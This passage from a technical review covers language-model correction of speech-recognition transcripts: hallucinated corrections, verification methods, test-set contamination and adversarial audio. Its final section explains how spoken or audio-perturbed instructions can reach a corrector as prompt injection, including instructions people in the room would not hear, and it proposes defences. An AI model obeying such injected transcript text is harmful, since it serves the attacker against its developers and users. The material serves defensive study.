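Giving Gemini the audio along with the draft transcript lowered the word error rate (WER) of its corrected transcripts by nearly 3 percentage points, with or without added noise. On 250 synthetic clips, the WER was 5.0% without the audio and 2.2% with it. After Kudryavtsev and colleagues added echo and background noise at 8 dB, the rates were 8.9% and 6.0%.

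A recogniser can also tidy its own output while it still has the audio. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* compares its built-in polishing with a second model that rewrites the raw transcript. The two scored almost equally for faithfulness on Alibaba's internal five-point scale (3.44 and 3.47), and the built-in version avoided the delay of running a second model.

### Checking the corrections

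A language model given a simple request to correct a transcript can make it much worse. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V2 Mandarin recogniser output with a character error rate (CER) of 5.06%. The "corrected" text had a CER of 53.10%. Most of the errors were insertions of extra text, which accounted for 38.76 percentage points. In English examples, correctors continued a story, repeated a word in a loop or returned nothing.

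Their remedy has three stages:

1. The model decides whether the sentence contains an error. If it finds none, the original stays.
2. The model locates the suspect word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding alternatives and chooses one. It tries again if it is not confident in the result.
3. The model checks that it has followed the required format and completed every step. If not, the software restores the original.

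In one example, the recogniser wrote that someone wanted to "bread" a new generation of bakers. The second stage compared the sounds of "breed", "bled" and "brand" and chose "breed". Fang and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Correction method | CER |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06% |
| Plain prompt | 53.10% |
| Error detection first | 8.19% |
| Step-by-step correction added | 7.05% |
| Repeated attempts added | 4.89% |
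| Final verification added | 4.69% |

Most of the method's benefit came from preventing the damage that the plain prompt had caused. The full method removed only about 7% of the errors in the uncorrected transcripts, and it used roughly four times as many input tokens as the plain prompt. GPT-4o did better with the same method, lowering the CER of a CTC decoder from 5.17% to 4.06%.

The full method with DeepSeek-V2 changed 1,568 sentences. It made 383 faulty sentences fully correct and introduced errors into 98 that had been correct. The other 1,087 had errors before and after the change, though some had fewer afterwards.

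Language models can make errors even when copying a correct transcript. The nine runaway outputs described in *SpeechMapper* occurred with a prompt optimised for copying, which gave an overall WER of only 0.1%. With a simpler instruction to repeat the sentence, Llama-3.1-8B had a WER of 1.4% and EuroLLM-9B had 3.9%. Whisper-large-v3's WER on the same audiobook test set is about 2%, so a poorly chosen corrector could add more errors than it had to fix.

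A stricter safeguard limits what the corrector can write. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) describes constraining decoding to the candidate list or to a lattice, which is a compact network of the recogniser's alternatives. This rules out invented continuations. It would also have ruled out "mar" in the Frisian sentence, because no candidate contained it.

### Test sentences the model has already read

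Memorisation may have helped some recognisers on masked recordings, and it can also make a corrector look better than it is. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the test text of LibriSpeech and Common Voice appears in public training collections for language models. LibriSpeech is made from audiobooks, so its text comes from published books.

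*Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech Recognition* reports a suspiciously good result on LibriSpeech for a text-only corrector built on Llama-3.1-8B, which received transcripts from Whisper and a CTC recogniser. Its WER was 1.4% on the easier test set and 3.1% on the harder one, compared with 2.0% and 3.7% for Whisper alone. A version that also received the audio scored 2.1% and 3.8%. In Dutch, adding the audio lowered the rates from 6.0% and 8.1% to 5.6% and 7.8%.

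The researchers suggest that Llama may have been trained on the books. That could explain why the corrector beat Whisper, but it does not by itself explain why adding audio made the results worse, because the versions with and without audio used the same language model. The worse results with audio fit better with their other suggestion, that the text-only version used none of its limited training on learning to interpret sound.

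Contamination may also matter less than these findings imply. Tseng and colleagues compared recognisers whose language models had been trained on the test text with recognisers whose models had not. The error rates differed only slightly, although the contaminated models gave the test sentences much higher probabilities. But a corrector may depend more on memorised text than a recogniser does, because it has no audio.

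Hao and colleagues tested a corrector on text that could not have been in its training data. They recorded four speakers reading 203 sentences, about half from a storybook with no electronic edition and half written for the study. GPT-5.1 lowered the WER from 21.1% to 13.8%, a relative reduction of 35%, compared with 34% on the public Frisian test set. Memorised test sentences therefore cannot account for most of the gain.

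### Correction as a defence against altered audio

No published work seems to have tested a large language model corrector against adversarial audio. Jin and colleagues tried six countermeasures against AudioShield, but all of them processed the audio or looked for inconsistencies in the transcript. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) rates the general robustness of correction as low to medium, below that of rescoring and fusion, but this is a broad judgement about practical use, not a measurement under attack.

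The nearest evidence comes from *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), which tested an attack on live speech with and without a language model in the recogniser's decoding. The language model lowered the WER on clean speech and under white noise but raised it under the attack. The attack had produced non-words, and the language model often split one into two real words.

Part of that increase may come from the scoring. Transcribing a spoken word as one nonsense word counts as one error, a substitution, but transcribing it as two real words counts as two, a substitution and an insertion. Even so, a reader is more likely to overlook wrong real words than nonsense.

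Whether correction helps probably depends on the kind of damage, since context can repair scattered errors only while enough correct words or recognisable misspellings remain around them. A universal perturbation made DeepSpeech transcribe "call you back" as "callyuack", which keeps enough letters for a corrector to guess the original. The start of the same sentence, "why didn't I", became "there ae little ied", from which few people would recover the original words.

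A fluent false sentence is much harder to repair. In the medical recordings, a speaker said "seizure" and Whisper wrote "see you soon". Gemini left the error unchanged when it had only the text and corrected it when it had the audio. Whisper made this error without an attack, but an attack that produces ordinary sentences would create the same problem. AudioShield made one service write "all right so", which contains no trace of what the speaker said.

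Some attacks are designed to produce plausible text. *IO-RAE* (2026), a method for protecting the privacy of recordings, uses a language model to propose replacements for the key words of a sentence, then alters the audio containing those words. If the replacements fit the context, the transcript gives a text-only corrector no more evidence of an error than the original words would.

A targeted perturbation sometimes produces the attacker's sentence with a few words wrong, and a corrector could complete the attack by fixing them. Żelasko and colleagues, for example, measured an error rate of 26% against the attacker's text on a partly defended recogniser. After a silencing attack, the corrector would receive an empty transcript and have nothing to correct.

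A corrector would have better evidence with transcripts from several recognisers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that different recognisers often produce different transcripts of the same protected recording, and that this could alert an eavesdropper that something is wrong. The disagreement would not reveal the spoken words, but if an attack worked on only one recogniser, another's transcript might still contain them.

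Comparing the transcript with the audio is a more direct check. *Trust but Verify* (2019) describes a defence that turns the transcript back into speech with a synthesiser and compares the result with the recording. A false sentence should match poorly, however fluent it is. In the experiment, the original speech came from the same synthesiser, which made the comparison easier than it would be with real voices.

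A corrector that receives the recording could make a similar comparison, but an attacker could then target its audio encoder too. It would protect best if its encoder were unrelated to the recogniser's, since many attacks transfer poorly between unrelated models.

### Instructions that survive transcription

Adding a corrector can make even a system with a conventional recogniser vulnerable to prompt injection. When the German-speaking caller in the earlier example asks for a translation, a CTC recogniser only transcribes the request. The corrector then receives the request as ordinary text alongside the developer's instructions, and may translate the sentence.

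Fang and colleagues recorded an accidental case of this confusion. Given the transcript "where is the nist hotel", the corrector replied to the speaker's question instead of correcting it, with the output "Sorry, i can't answer this question." There seem to be no published success rates for attacks that deliberately put instructions in transcripts sent to a corrector.

The words need not sound like a command. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which one harmless-looking word, chosen from a suitable vocabulary, diverts a model from its task. The recogniser would have to transcribe the word correctly, but it usually does when speech is clear. An attacker with access to the recogniser's parameters could also add a targeted perturbation to the audio, so that the transcript contains an instruction people in the room would not hear.

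Asking the same model to verify its correction offers limited protection, because the injected text may influence the verification too. A separate program can compare the output with the original transcript and restore the original if too many words have changed. This check would have caught the reply about the hotel, but it would also have rejected the correct change from "see you soon" to "seizure". Constraining decoding to the recogniser's candidates is stricter still, because an injected request could then do little more than influence which of the recogniser's words the corrector chose.
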